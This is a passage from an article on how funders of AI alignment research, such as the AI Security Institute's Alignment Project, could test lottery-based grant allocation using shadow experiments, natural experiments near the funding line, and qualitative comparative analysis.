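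Seven years is a long time in AI, even though alignment researchers would not need to wait for a medicine to reach patients. A long series of rounds also requires a funder that keeps running them. When the AI Security Institute announced its 60 grants, it promised to open another round in the summer, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

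### Cheaper ways to learn

Stafford and colleagues suggest several alternatives for funders that can't run a full trial. The most suitable for alignment research is a shadow experiment, in which a funder makes its awards as usual and calculates how a lottery would have distributed awards among the same proposals. The calculation covers every possible draw, so the result doesn't depend on the luck of a single draw.

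The AI Security Institute could run a shadow experiment with the 800 applications it already has. A second panel with different assumptions would read all of them, or a random sample, and mark the ones it considered fundable. Analysts would classify each proposal by the assumptions it depends on, then compare the 60 actual grants with the range of portfolios that a two-panel draw would have produced. If the actual grants were as varied as those portfolios, a lottery would add little. If all the actual grants shared an assumption that the second panel rejected, the institute would have found a gap in its portfolio. The experiment can't show whether the missing projects would have succeeded, because nobody funds them.

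Natural experiments can provide some evidence on outcomes. Projects just above and just below a funding line are usually similar, so a later difference between them mostly reflects the grant. The Alignment Project funded 60 projects and left 41 shortlisted applicants without money, and the institute could follow up on the 41 to compare the two groups. Both groups are small, and even fewer projects were close to the line, so only a very large effect would be visible. The comparison would also leave out everyone who failed to reach the shortlist.

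For small numbers of projects, Stafford and colleagues mention qualitative comparative analysis, which works with roughly 8 to 200 cases. Researchers record a few yes-or-no facts about each case and use logic to find combinations that always or never accompany success. They might find, for example, that every successful theoretical project had a supporter on one panel and a collaborator who ran experiments. A few dozen cases can produce such a pattern by chance, so it would be a hypothesis to test in the next round. Statistical methods that try to infer causes from ordinary grant records need far more data, collected over decades from several funders, some of which must have used lotteries.

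Merle Jacob, who reviewed the article by Stafford and colleagues, doubted that trials across several funders would be practical, because funders usually have different powers and legal duties. Alignment may be an exception, since the Alignment Project already pools money from governments, companies and foundations, and a few donors see a large share of the field's proposals. If applicants consented, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the institute could give two opposed panels access to one year's applications and measure how much the panels' choices overlap before any funder changed how it awards money.
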